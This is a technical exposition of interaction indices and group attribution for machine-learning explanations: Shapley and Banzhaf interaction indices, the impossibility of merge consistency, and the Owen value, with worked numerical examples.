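Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, close this gap with axioms that rule out negative scores in certain games, including all positive multiples of unanimity games. The score for the multiple √2 then lies between the scores for a fraction slightly below √2 and one slightly above it, and choosing fractions closer to √2 brings those two scores as close together as we like.

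A linear rule is determined by its scores in the unanimity games. In the running example, a linear rule for {a, b} consists of seven numbers, one for each dividend. The dummy axiom determines which of these numbers must be zero.

### Two readings of the dummy axiom

For a null variable i, the two readings are:

- Interaction reading: every set that contains i scores 0.
- Group reading: adding i to a set leaves its value unchanged.

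For example, suppose a model with two variables, a and d, outputs 1 when a is visible and 0 otherwise. Variable d is null, and a always adds 1. Under both readings, {d} gets the value 0 and {a} gets 1, the amount a adds on its own. However, no rule can satisfy both readings, because {a, d} must get 0 under the interaction reading and the same value as {a}, which is 1, under the group reading.

The clash extends beyond this small model. If we add an input that does not affect the output to any model, the group reading requires a group S to have the same value as S together with the added input, while the interaction reading requires the larger group to have value 0. A rule that obeyed both would have to give 0 to every group in the original model.

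The interaction reading also conflicts with block efficiency, which requires the values of the blocks of any partition to add up to v(N) − v(∅). If {a, d} is the only block, its value must be 1, but the interaction reading gives it 0. The conflict remains if we add a third variable b that always contributes 2. The blocks {a, d} and {b} then get 0 and 2, although the output rises by 3. The interaction reading is compatible with interaction efficiency, which requires the scores of all sets up to a chosen size to add up to the output. In the game of a and d, the scores of {a}, {d} and {a, d} are 1, 0 and 0.

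The two readings measure different things. Suppose a user outlines a dog in a photograph and accidentally includes one background pixel that the model ignores. The interaction reading gives the whole region a score of 0. This score is correct if the user wants to know whether all these pixels work together, but wrong as the region's share of the output. The readings also differ for the pair of interchangeable words, which contributes 1 to the output but has an interaction of −1.

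Grabisch and Roubens state the interaction reading for all dummies, not only null variables. A dummy gets its own worth as a single variable, and any larger set that contains it scores 0. With additivity, the null version also gives these larger sets a score of 0. For a dummy i, the split used earlier for single variables gives one part where every variable except i is null and a remainder where i is null. A larger set containing i therefore includes a null variable in both parts and scores 0 in each. *An interaction index for multichoice games* (Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche, 2018) starts from the null version when it extends the theory to players who can take part at several levels.

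### Discrete derivatives

We can measure how a and b work together by how much a's presence changes what b adds. With c masked, b adds 1 without a and 5 with a, a difference of 4. With c visible, b adds 1 without a and 11 with a, a difference of 10. Measuring how b's presence changes what a adds gives the same two differences.

These differences are discrete derivatives. For a set S and a coalition T of other variables, the general formula is

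Δ_S v(T) = Σ_{L ⊆ S} (−1)^{|S| − |L|} v(T ∪ L)

For a pair, this is v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T). A positive result means that the two variables reinforce each other when T is visible, and a negative result means that they partly replace each other. For larger sets, the derivative measures how much one more variable changes the interaction of the others:

Δ_{S ∪ {i}} v(T) = Δ_S v(T ∪ {i}) − Δ_S v(T)

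Revealing c raises the interaction of a and b from 4 to 10, so the derivative for all three variables is 6. We also get 6 by revealing b, which raises the interaction of a and c from 2 to 8, or by revealing a, which raises the interaction of b and c from 0 to 6.

In the last case, b and c do not interact when a is masked but do when a is visible, so a zero must be interpreted carefully. Fujimoto and colleagues also warn that a zero for a larger set means only that its members do not all interact simultaneously. Some of them may still interact in pairs.

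Dividends give the same quantities more directly. The derivative of S at T is the sum of the dividends of every set that combines S with a subset of T, including the empty subset. For example, with c visible, the derivative of {a, b} is I(ab) + I(abc) = 4 + 6 = 10. When every variable outside S is masked, the derivative of S equals the dividend of S.

### The representation theorem

Grabisch and Roubens prove that linearity, anonymity and the interaction reading restrict a rule to the form

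score of S = Σ_{T ⊆ N∖S} p(|S|, |T|) · Δ_S v(T)

For a given number of variables, the weights p depend only on the sizes of S and T. The same rules can also be written with dividends:

score of S = Σ_{T ⊇ S} q(|S|, |T|) · I(T)

*SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) calls these rules cardinal interaction indices because the weights depend only on the sizes, or cardinalities, of the sets.

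Three variables are enough to show how the proof works. By linearity, the score of {a, b} is a sum of the outputs on the seven non-empty coalitions, each multiplied by some constant. In the unanimity game u_bc, variable a is null, so {a, b} must score 0. That game is worth 1 on bc and abc only, so the constants for bc and abc must cancel. Using u_ac in the same way shows that the constants for ac and abc cancel. The game u_c then requires the constants for c, ac, bc and abc to add up to 0, so the constant for c must equal the one for abc. Finally, u_a and u_b make the constants for a and b the negative of the one for ab. Five equations have left only two free constants:

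score of {a, b} = p₀ · (v(ab) − v(a) − v(b)) + p₁ · (v(abc) − v(ac) − v(bc) + v(c))

The brackets are the two derivatives, so in the example the score is 4p₀ + 10p₁.

For more variables, working with dividends is quicker. If some member of S is missing from T, that member is null in the game u_T, so S gets a score of 0 in that game. Only the dividends of sets that contain all of S can therefore contribute to S's score, and anonymity makes their weights depend only on the sizes of the sets. Under the group reading, the dividends of sets that contain only some members of S can contribute too. No set contains only part of a single variable, so the two readings give the same formula for single variables and differ only for larger sets.

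Many indices fit the theorem. The table gives their weights for a set S of size s inside a set T of size t. The last column gives the score of the two tokens of "raining" in the game that needs all five tokens.

| Index | Weight on I(T) | {a, b} | "raining" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi dividend | 1 if T = S, otherwise 0 | 4 | 0 |
| External interaction index | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/(t − s + 1) | 7 | 1/4 |
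| Banzhaf interaction index | 1/2^(t − s) | 7 | 1/8 |
| Chaining interaction index | s/t | 8 | 2/5 |
| Intersection Shapley value | 1/t | 4 | 1/5 |

The dividend measures the interaction when all other variables are masked, and the external index measures it when they are all visible. Marichal and Roubens introduced the chaining index in *The Chaining Interaction Index among Players in Cooperative Games*. It is the average, over all orders in which the variables can arrive, of the derivative of S when its last member arrives. The last of a and b arrives before c in one third of the orders and after c in the rest, so the index is (1/3)(4) + (2/3)(10) = 8.

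All of these indices except the Intersection Shapley value are weighted averages of derivatives, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The theorem does not require this. For {a, b}, the Intersection Shapley value has weights of 1/6 and 1/3.

Fujimoto and colleagues add two kinds of axiom to make the scores true averages. Their monotonicity axioms rule out negative weights. For example, if no pair of variables ever has a negative derivative, no pair may have a negative score. A stronger dummy axiom makes the weights add up to 1. If a group has no effect until all its members are present, and then always adds the same amount, its score must equal that amount. The Intersection Shapley value violates this axiom because it gives {a, b} a score of 1/2 in the game u_ab, where the axiom requires 1.

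The theorem also helps with computation. Fumagalli and colleagues rewrite every index in the family as a weighted sum of the model's outputs. The weight of v(T) in the score of S depends only on the sizes of S, T and their overlap, so one run of the model can contribute to the scores of all sets. For example, in the Shapley interaction index, the output on {a, c} has weight −1/2 in the score of {a, b} and +1/2 in the score of {a, c}. Their method, SHAP-IQ, samples masked inputs and can estimate any index in the family.

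### Why the score is no longer unique

Linearity, anonymity and the dummy axiom do not determine the value of a single variable either, since the Shapley and Banzhaf values both satisfy them. Adding efficiency determines it, because each member's share of u_abc must then be 1/3.

Symmetry also gives the three pairs in u_abc equal scores, but efficiency for single variables says nothing about what those scores are. Interaction efficiency does include the pairs, but it is still not enough. If each variable scores x and each pair scores y, and larger sets get no score, the requirement is

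3x + 3y = 1

One solution gives each variable 1/3 and each pair 0, another gives each variable 0 and each pair 1/3, and infinitely many lie in between. Tsai and colleagues point out that the four axioms no longer give a unique rule once we score sets of more than one variable. We need a further condition to determine how much of a joint effect goes to sets of each size.

### The recursion axiom and the Shapley interaction index

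Grabisch and Roubens add a condition that links the score of a set to the values of single variables. For a pair, they start from the value of the two variables merged into one. This should equal the value of each variable when the other is absent, plus an amount for their interaction:

value of [ab] = value of a without b + value of b without a + interaction of a and b

In the example, the merged-unit value is 11, a is worth 3 without b, and b is worth 1 without a. The interaction is therefore 11 − 3 − 1 = 7.

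The same condition can be stated for sets of any size. For any member j of S, the score of S must equal the score of the remaining members when j is always visible, minus their score when j is always masked. With b always visible, a adds 6 when c is masked and 14 when c is visible, an average of 10. With b always masked, a adds 2 and 4 in the same two cases, an average of 3. The difference is again 7. For {a, b, c}, the score is the interaction of a and b with c visible, 10, minus their interaction with c masked, 4, which equals 6.

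This recursion determines the scores of all larger sets once the values of single variables are known. If those are Shapley values, the result is the Shapley interaction index:

SI(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ N∖S} ( |T|! (n − |S| − |T|)! / (n − |S| + 1)! ) · Δ_S v(T) = Σ_{T ⊇ S} I(T) / (|T| − |S| + 1)

For {a, b}, the first formula averages 4 and 10, and the second adds 4 and 6/2, so both give 7. According to Fujimoto and colleagues, Guillermo Owen defined this index for pairs, and Toshiaki Murofushi and S. Soneda rediscovered it twenty years later. Grabisch then extended it to larger sets. If the single-variable values are Banzhaf values, the same recursion gives the Banzhaf interaction index.

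The recursion axiom is harder to defend than the others. Tsai and colleagues consider it less natural because it makes the scores unique by specifying how larger sets are scored. Fujimoto and colleagues call it "tailor-made" and replace it with a version of reduced partnership consistency for interaction scores. This version gives "raining" 1/4 in the five-token game, as reduced partnership consistency did for group values.

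The new condition is equivalent to the recursion under the other axioms and is easier to understand, but it is not the only plausible choice. Fujimoto and colleagues also consider a rule that makes the group's score equal to one member's value times a factor that depends only on the group's size. Together with efficiency for single variables, this rule leads to the chaining index, which gives "raining" 2/5. To choose between the two indices, we still have to decide whether two inseparable tokens should count as one variable or two.

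The Shapley interaction index does not satisfy interaction efficiency. Here are its scores for every set in the example:

| Set | a | b | c | ab | ac | bc | abc | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 7 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 39 |

The scores of the single variables add up to the whole output of 18, so interaction efficiency would require the other scores to add up to 0. Instead they add up to 21, because the index counts the same joint effects several times. The dividend of a single variable counts once. A pair's dividend counts once in total for its two members and once more for the pair itself. The dividend of {a, b, c} counts once across the three variables, one and a half times across the three pairs and once for the full set, or 3.5 times in all. In the example, the dividends add up to 6 for the single variables, 6 for the pairs and 6 for the full set, so the scores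 add up to 6 · 1 + 6 · 2 + 6 · 3.5 = 39. A linear index can satisfy interaction efficiency only if its weights make every dividend count exactly once.

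## Why a group's value cannot always equal the sum of its members' values

When a group is merged into a single unit, its Shapley value may not equal the sum of its members' Shapley values. In the running example, a and b get 7 and 5, but the merged unit [ab] gets 11. Most readers who see an attribution of 3 units to "rain" and 4 to "-ing" will assume that "raining" is worth 7, and that an attribution over whole words would give the same number. They would not expect an interaction score for the group to equal that sum, because an interaction score measures a joint effect rather than a total contribution.

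Merge consistency requires a merged group's value to equal the sum of its members' values before the merge, for every group and every game. It makes sense for any rule, not only the Shapley value, because we can apply the same rule before and after merging. Zheng and colleagues study a different conflict, between the sum of the members' values and φ(S), the group value they define, which leaves out interactions that include some but not all members of S.

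### Which interactions cause the gap

Take an interaction T with p members inside the group S and q members outside it, where p is at least 1. The sum of members includes p/(p+q) of I(T), and the merged-unit value includes 1/(q+1) of it. The difference is

p/(p+q) − 1/(q+1) = q(p − 1) / ((p+q)(q+1))

This is zero only if p = 1 or q = 0. With p = 1, merging does not change the number of players who share the dividend, and with q = 0 the group gets all of it either way. In the running example, only I(abc) has p = 2 and q = 1, so it accounts for the whole gap between 12 and 11.

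The gap is small for a pair of tokens but can be very large for a region of an image:

| Members of T inside S | Members of T outside S | Share as a sum of members | Share as a merged unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 40% | 25% |
| 99 | 1 | 99% | 50% |
| 99 | 9 | 92% | 10% |

The Shapley value counts heads. A region of 99 pixels has 99 claims on the interaction before the merger and one claim after it.

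Merging lowers the group's value when the dividend is positive and raises it when the dividend is negative. Suppose a model outputs 1 when at least two of three words are visible, and 0 otherwise. Each pair has a dividend of 1, and the three words together have a dividend of 1 − 3 = −2. Each word has a value of 1/3, so the values of two words sum to 2/3. If we merge those two, the new unit produces the whole output by itself and has a value of 1. The increase of 1/3 is one sixth of 2, as the formula predicts.

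### No other rule closes the gap

A short proof shows that no rule, whether the Shapley value or a less familiar one, can be merge consistent if it satisfies efficiency and gives null variables 0.

Consider three models that read "rain", "-ing" and "cats". The first outputs 1 when all three tokens are visible and 0 otherwise. The second requires only "rain" and "cats", and the third only "-ing" and "cats". Merging "rain" and "-ing" into "raining" turns all three into the same game, which is worth 1 when "raining" and "cats" are both visible. Any rule must therefore give "raining" the same value in all three. Merge consistency then requires the values of "rain" and "-ing" to add up to that value in each model.

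Now call the variables 1, 2 and 3, and let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be their values in the unanimity game u_123. Each of the three possible pairs makes three unanimity games identical:

| Merged pair | Games that become identical | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | u_123, u_13, u_23 | In u_13, variable 1 gets x₁ + x₂. In u_23, variable 2 gets x₁ + x₂. |
| 1 and 3 | u_123, u_12, u_23 | In u_12, variable 1 gets x₁ + x₃. In u_23, variable 3 gets x₁ + x₃. |
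| 2 and 3 | u_123, u_12, u_13 | In u_12, variable 2 gets x₂ + x₃. In u_13, variable 3 gets x₂ + x₃. |

In the top row, for example, variables 1 and 2 together get x₁ + x₂ in u_123, so they must also get x₁ + x₂ in u_13. Variable 2 is null in u_13 and gets 0, so variable 1 gets all of x₁ + x₂.

Efficiency requires the values of 1 and 2 in u_12 to add up to 1:

(x₁ + x₃) + (x₂ + x₃) = 1

Efficiency in u_123 gives x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1, so x₃ must be 0. The same calculation for u_13 gives x₂ = 0, and for u_23 it gives x₁ = 0. But then the three values add up to 0 instead of 1, so no such rule exists.

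The proof uses neither additivity nor symmetry, and it merges only pairs. It extends to inputs with more than three variables, because we can add null variables to the games above without changing the equations. No conflict arises with two variables, because the only possible merger combines the whole input into one group.

Game theorists know merge consistency as collusion neutrality, usually in a version where the colluding players stay in the game as separate players. Van den Brink (2012), in *Efficiency and collusion neutrality in cooperative games and networks*, proves that it is incompatible with efficiency and the null condition. Cho and Ju (2016), in *Inclusive Collusion Neutrality on Networks*, use the same unanimity games but solve the equations in a different order. They start with the games that need only two of the three variables, where the conditions force a split of 1/2 each,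 even without assuming symmetry. Every pair must then also get 1/2 in u_123, so the three variables' values total 3/4, but efficiency requires them to total 1.

### Dropping efficiency or the null condition

Merge consistency nearly implies efficiency. Merging all the variables leaves one player, whose worth is v(N) − v(∅). If a lone player receives its own worth, merge consistency requires the values of the separate variables to add up to v(N) − v(∅), which is efficiency. The dummy axiom gives a lone player its own worth and null variables zero, so it conflicts with merge consistency even if we drop the efficiency axiom.

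Suppose we assume nothing about lone players. The total of all values still depends only on v(N) − v(∅), because that is all the lone player's game contains. The total is therefore the same number t in each of the four unanimity games, and the equation for u_12 becomes t + x₃ = t. Again x₃ = 0, and likewise x₁ = x₂ = 0, so t = 0. The same holds when the games are multiplied by any constant, so the values would add up to 0 for every model. This result does not apply to the Banzhaf value, which is merge consistent only for pairs.

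If we drop the null condition, some rules do make a group's value equal the sum of its members' values, however we split the sentence. For example, we could divide the output for "raining cats and dogs" in proportion to the number of letters, which gives "rain" 4/18, "-ing" 3/18 and "raining" 7/18. Van den Brink (2009), in *Efficiency and Collusion Neutrality of Solutions for Cooperative TU-Games*, shows that every linear rule that satisfies efficiency and collusion neutrality divides the worth of the full set according to weights fixed in advance. If we add symmetry, only equal division remains. We can't use any of these rules to find which words the model used, because a word the model ignores still gets its usual share.

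Some conditions about mergers can be satisfied. *Consecutive amalgamations and an axiomatization of the Shapley value* (1995) combines a different consistency condition, on successive mergers of two players, with a standard rule for two-person games. The Shapley value is the only value that satisfies both.

### Requiring an inequality instead of equality

Merge consistency combines two inequalities, and one of them may be enough. Knudsen and Østerdal (2005), in *Merging and splitting in cooperative games*, call a rule merging-proof if a group never gains by merging into one player, and splitting-proof if a player never gains by splitting into several. They are concerned with people or firms who manipulate a division, but an analyst can manipulate an attribution in the same way. An analyst who wants a phrase to look important may be able to raise its value by treating it as one unit if the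 rule is not merging-proof, or by cutting it into more pieces if the rule is not splitting-proof.

Knudsen and Østerdal also prove that no efficient, anonymous rule can have both properties, even without the null condition. In their three-player game, players 1 and 2 are each worth 1 alone, and player 3 is worth 2. The pair {1, 2} is worth 4, each of the other pairs is worth 3, and all three players together are worth 6.

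Merging 1 and 2 leaves two units worth 4 and 2 separately and 6 together. Merging two of three identical players who each add 2 gives the same game. Those two must get 4, so [12] gets 4 and each of the original players gets 2. Merging 2 and 3 instead leaves units worth 3 and 1 separately and 6 together. Merging three of four identical players can also give this game. In that four-player game, one player is worth 1, two are worth 2, three are worth 3 and all four are worth 6. Each of the four gets 1.5, so the merged three must get 4.5, and so must [23]. But players 2 and 3 of the original game get only 4 in total. The letter-count rule avoids this contradiction because it uses information that is not in the game.

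Some rules have just one of the two properties. Equal division, for example, is merging-proof because a merged group counts as one player and gets one share. Knudsen and Østerdal look for rules that also give every coalition at least its own worth. The divisions that meet this requirement form the core, and they give null players 0. On the set of all games with a nonempty core, no anonymous rule that always chooses from the core is merging-proof or splitting-proof.

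Such rules exist for convex games, in which a player never adds less when more of the others are present. One is the Dutta-Ray solution, which picks the most equal division in the core and is merging-proof. For convex games where every player is worth something alone, Knudsen and Østerdal also construct a splitting-proof rule. It orders the players from lowest to highest by what each adds when everyone else is already present, then gives each player what it adds when the players arrive in that order. If players tie, the rule averages over the possible orders.

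The running example is convex, so all these rules apply to it:

| Rule | a | b | c | a and b, added | [ab] | b and c, added | [bc] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 7 | 5 | 6 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Dutta-Ray solution | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| Splitting-proof rule | 14 | 1 | 3 | 15 | 15 | 4 | 16 |

Both alternatives to the Shapley value satisfy efficiency and the null condition but not additivity, and neither reduces the difference between the two ways of valuing a group. Under the splitting-proof rule, a arrives last and gets 14. If b and c are merged, the merged unit adds 16 when it comes last, so it overtakes a in the ranking, and the value of b and c together rises from 4 to 16.

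Convexity is also a strong assumption about a trained model. A classifier that can recognise a dog from either the head or the tail violates it, because the tail adds less once the head is visible.

### When merging raises or lowers a Shapley value

Even in convex games, merging can change a group's Shapley value in either direction. In one example from Knudsen and Østerdal, four identical players are worth 1 alone, 3 in pairs, 6 in threes and 9 together. The Shapley values of any two add up to 9/2, but the two get 14/3 when merged into one player. Merging raises the pair's value by 1/6 because every set of three has a dividend of 0 and the full set has a dividend of −1. In their other example, three players are worth 1 alone and 2 in pairs. If all three together are worth 4, the full set has a dividend of 1, and merging a pair lowers its value from 8/3 to 5/2.

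For pairs, *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining* (Segal, 2003) gives a condition in terms of complementarity, or how much two players reinforce each other, rather than dividends. Merging two players raises their combined value if the other players reduce their complementarity, and lowers it if the other players increase it. In the running example, a and b reinforce each other by 4 when c is masked and by 10 when c is visible, so merging them lowers their combined value. In the model that needs any two of three words, the interaction between two words is 1 when the third is masked and −1 when it is visible, so merging them raises their combined value.

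Segal obtains the condition by splitting a merger, in which a takes control of b, into two contracts. Under exclusion, b contributes nothing until a arrives. Under inclusion, b arrives with a if it has not arrived already. According to *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining*, exclusion raises the joint value of a and b when b complements the other players in a's absence, and inclusion raises it when b can substitute for them in a's presence. In the example, b and c do not interact when a is masked, so exclusion leaves the joint value at 12. When a is visible, b and c add 6 more together than they do separately, so inclusion lowers the joint value to 11. The merger's effect is the sum of the two changes, 0 and −1, so it lowers the joint value by 1.

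For some classes of games, merging players is known never to lower, or never to raise, their joint Shapley value. Derks and Tijs (2000), in *On merge properties of the Shapley value*, look for conditions on the worths and on a partition under which merging the players of each block does not harm them, and report two classes of such games from telecommunications. Haller (1994), in *Collusion Properties of Values*, studies voting games with proxy agreements, in which one player acts for two, which amounts to merging them. Haller finds that this lowers the two players' joint Shapley value in some weighted voting games, but cannot do so in non-trivial majority games where each player has one vote. The dividend formula shows that merging never raises a group's Shapley value if no set of three or more variables has a negative dividend.

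### Tying variables together without merging them

Software that groups "rain" and "-ing" may still count them as two players and only change how it masks them. It could hide both tokens whenever either is hidden, or show both whenever either is shown. Platz and Østerdal (2010), in *Forming and Dissolving Partnerships in Cooperative Game Situations*, call an arrangement like the former a partnership, in which no member contributes until all are present. Haller's association agreement corresponds to the latter. For {a, b} in the running example, the joint Shapley values are:

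| Treatment of a and b | Joint value |
|---|---|
| Separate variables | 12 |
| Partnership: hide both unless both are visible | 12⅓ |
| Merger into one player | 11 |
| Association: show both if either is visible | 9⅔ |

The partnership between a and b gains from I(ac) = 2. Without the partnership, a and c share these 2 units equally. With it, the effect appears only if b is visible too, so all three share the units equally and a and b together get two thirds. The chaining value gives {a, b} the same total, 12⅓, because it divides every dividend in this way. Platz and Østerdal prove that, under the Shapley value, forming a partnership never lowers the members' total in a convex game with non-negative worths. A merger can lower the total because the members then receive only one share of each dividend between them.

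A partnership can also give credit to a variable that does nothing. Suppose the output is 1 when b and c are both visible and 0 otherwise, so a has no effect. If a and b form a partnership, masking a also hides b, so all three variables become necessary and a gets 1/3. The joint value of a and b rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Platz and Østerdal use this game to show that no rule satisfying symmetry, efficiency and the null condition can prevent partnerships from raising their members' joint value, even if all games are convex. If revealing a player never lowers the worth, some rules ensure that a partnership never lowers its members' joint value. One of them gives equal shares to all players who are not null.

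### Merging only neighbours

The impossibility proof merges every pair of three variables. In a sentence, we may only want to merge adjacent tokens, so a and c never merge unless b joins them. This restriction is enough to make merge consistency possible. To achieve it, we can reveal the tokens from left to right and give each one the change in output that it causes. For a, b and c, this gives 2, 5 and 11. Together, a and b get 7, the same as [ab] gets when it comes first. In general, a run of adjacent tokens causes the same total change whether we reveal them one by one or all at once. This method also satisfies efficiency and the null condition.

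Reading from right to left works equally well and gives a, b and c the values 14, 1 and 3. Averaging the two directions also works and gives 8, 3 and 7. Under this average, {a, b} gets 11 whether its members' values are added or the pair is merged into one unit, and {b, c} gets 10 either way.

The same solution does not work for images. Cho and Ju allow only connected groups in a network to collude, and prove that the conflict returns if the network contains a cycle. If pixels are linked to their neighbours, any four pixels that form a square are a cycle.

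For networks that branch but contain no cycles, Cho and Ju propose rules that start from a chosen root. Each variable gets the worth of the group containing it and everything beyond it, minus the worth of each separate branch beyond it. They state that these rules satisfy the null condition on every network without cycles, but the following game is a counterexample. Let a, b and c lie on a line in that order, with b as the root, and let the output be 1 when a and c are both visible and 0 otherwise. Variable b is null, but it gets 1 − 0 − 0 = 1.

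Van den Brink avoids the problem by also using the network to restrict the game. If a and c can produce nothing together without b, then b is not null. For such network games, Park and Ju (2016) show that efficiency, the null condition and collusion neutrality are compatible exactly when the network is a tree (a connected network without cycles). A language model need not satisfy this restriction, since it can respond to "rain" and "dogs" when every token between them is masked.

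The two-direction average is still available for plain text, but it violates symmetry. Suppose the output needs all five tokens of "raining cats and dogs". The left-to-right rule gives all the value to "dogs", and the right-to-left rule gives it all to "rain". Their average gives "rain" and "dogs" 1/2 each and gives "-ing", "cats" and "and" nothing, although removing any one of the five tokens makes the output disappear.

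## Methods that give up one axiom to handle groups

No rule satisfies efficiency, the null condition and merge consistency for every group and every game, so a method that values words or image regions has to relax a requirement. The Banzhaf value gives up efficiency. The Owen value and several weighted rules give up full symmetry because they treat a variable differently according to its group, weight or position. Other methods keep the Shapley value but merge only variables that interact little with the rest of the input.

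### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value averages what a variable adds over all coalitions of the other variables, with the same weight on each coalition:

Ba(i) = (1/2^(n−1)) · Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

In the running example, a adds 2 to the empty coalition, 6 to {b}, 4 to {c} and 14 to {b, c}, so its value is 26/4 = 6.5. Variables b and c get 4.5 and 5.5. The values add up to 16.5 instead of 18, which violates efficiency. The other three axioms hold. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to power indices for explainable AI, traces the failure to the weights, which do not depend on the size of the coalition.

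In return, when two variables merge, the value of the merged unit equals the sum of their separate values. The unit [ab] adds 7 without c and 15 with c, so its Banzhaf value is the average, 11, which equals 6.5 + 4.5. This equality for pairs, now known as 2-efficiency, goes back to *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value* (Lehrer, 1988).

The equality follows from how the Banzhaf value divides dividends. Each member of T gets I(T)/2^(|T|−1). Merging two members makes T smaller by one and doubles each member's share, so the merged variable gets as much as the two did together. If each other variable is visible with probability p, a member gets a fraction p^(|T|−1) of I(T), and merging replaces the pair's combined fraction of 2p^(|T|−1) with p^(|T|−2). The two are equal only for p = 1/2. According to *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025),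 the Banzhaf value is the only probabilistic value with 2-efficiency.

Casajus (2010), in *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value*, proves that the dummy axiom and 2-efficiency already single out this value, without symmetry or additivity. A small case shows how. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the values in the unanimity game on three variables. Merging 3 into 1 leaves the game u_12, where variable 1 gets x₁ + x₃. Merging 3 into 2 leaves the same game, where variable 2 gets x₂ + x₃. If 1 and 2 then merge as well, a single player remains, and the dummy axiom gives it 1. Therefore

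x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ = 1

Exchanging the roles of the variables gives two more equations of this kind, and the only solution is 1/4 for each variable. If we also assume additivity, it is enough to require that merging two variables never lowers their joint value. By additivity, the values in the game −v are the negatives of those in v, so applying the condition to −v shows that merging never raises the joint value either.

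The equality fails for three variables. In u_123, their values add up to 3/4, but the three merged into one unit get 1. This happens because 2-efficiency doesn't constrain the values of variables outside the merged pair. In the running example, merging a and b raises c's value from 5.5 to 7, so merging [ab] with c gives 11 + 7 = 18 rather than 11 + 5.5 = 16.5.

Merging two pairs at the same time causes the same problem. Suppose a model needs four tokens that form two words. Each token has a Banzhaf value of 1/8, so the tokens of one word add up to 1/4, but each word gets 1/2 in an explanation over whole words. The error is much larger for image regions. If the output needs ten pixels, their values add up to 10/512, or about 2% of what the region gets as a single input.

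The total can also exceed the model's output. In the model that needs any two of three words, each word gets 1/2, for a total of 1.5. Rescaling the values to the right total doesn't help with groups. In the running example, it gives a and b 12 together, but [ab] still gets 11, because the values in the merged game already add up to 18 and rescaling leaves them unchanged. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators* recommends 2-efficiency for settings where players can combine into subgroups, such as federated learning, in which many clients train one model together. This recommendation is sound for a single pair, but larger groups need a different rule.

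### The Owen value

Guillermo Owen's 1977 value requires the analyst to choose in advance how to divide the variables into blocks. Like the Shapley value, it averages what a variable adds across orders of arrival, but it uses only the orders in which the members of each block arrive consecutively. With the blocks {a, b} and {c}, this excludes the orders a, c, b and b, c, a. Across the four remaining orders, a adds an average of (2 + 6 + 4 + 14)/4 = 6.5, b adds 4.5 and c adds 7.

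These values add up to 18, and a and b together get 11, exactly what [ab] gets as a merged unit. Variable c gets 7 both before and after the merger, which the Banzhaf value doesn't achieve. *What Moved the Alarm Score?* (2026), which uses blocks of two, shows why the sums agree. Suppose the blocks in R have already arrived. Half the time a comes before b, and half the time it comes after, so on average a and b add

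a: ½ [ v(R ∪ a) − v(R) + v(R ∪ ab) − v(R ∪ b) ]

b: ½ [ v(R ∪ b) − v(R) + v(R ∪ ab) − v(R ∪ a) ]

The outputs with only one of the two variables visible cancel in the sum, leaving v(R ∪ ab) − v(R), which is the amount the merged unit adds.

He, Shan and Zhou (2025), in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, list Owen's five axioms. Efficiency, additivity and the null condition are unchanged. Symmetry becomes two weaker conditions:

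- Symmetry within blocks: two interchangeable variables in the same block get the same value.
- Symmetry between blocks: if two blocks are interchangeable when each counts as one player, their members' values have the same sum.

On a unanimity game these axioms leave no choice. If T has members in m blocks, those blocks are interchangeable and get 1/m each. Within a block, the members of T are interchangeable and the other variables are null, so the members of T divide the 1/m equally. Additivity then gives the value for every game:

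Owen value of i = Σ_{T ∋ i} I(T) / ( m_T · |B(i) ∩ T| )

B(i) is the block containing i, and m_T is the number of blocks that T intersects. In the running example, a and b each get a quarter of I(abc), and c gets half.

This unequal split is where full symmetry fails. In u_abc all three variables do the same work, but c gets twice as much as a because it has a block to itself. The values also depend on the partition:

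| Blocks | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a}, {b}, {c} | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| {a, b}, {c} | 6.5 | 4.5 | 7 |
| {a, c}, {b} | 6.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| {b, c}, {a} | 8 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Variable c ranks first when a is grouped with b and last when a is grouped with c, although the model and the input stay the same. Also, the values of a group's members add up to the value of the merged unit only for the chosen blocks. With the blocks {a, b} and {c}, the values of b and c add up to 11.5, but the merged unit [bc] gets 10.

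Applying the Shapley value twice also gives the Owen value, as Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga (2008) describe in *The axiomatic approach to three values in games with coalition structure*. The first application divides the output among the blocks and gives [ab] 11. The second divides the 11 between a and b in a smaller game, where each subset of the block is worth what it would get from the first step if the rest of the block were absent. Each variable gets its value in the other's absence (3 for a and 1 for b) plus half of their interaction of 7, so a gets 6.5 and b gets 4.5.

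Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga also discuss a drawback that John Harsanyi pointed out. In a unanimity game, players do better on their own than as members of a block. In u_abc, variables a and b get a total of 2/3 separately but only 1/2 as a block. A word's tokens can therefore lose credit in an explanation merely because the analyst grouped them.

### Owen values in explanations with several levels

The main reason for using Owen values in practice is that the values of a group's members add up to the value of the group. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) applies them to models that read a sequence of events with several features each, so the features' values add up to the Shapley value of their event. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) treats the past load (earlier values of the quantity to forecast) as one block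 beside the other inputs, then divides the block's value among seven days. In that model, masking a day's load also hides the day's other features, and the calculation assumes that this has a negligible effect.

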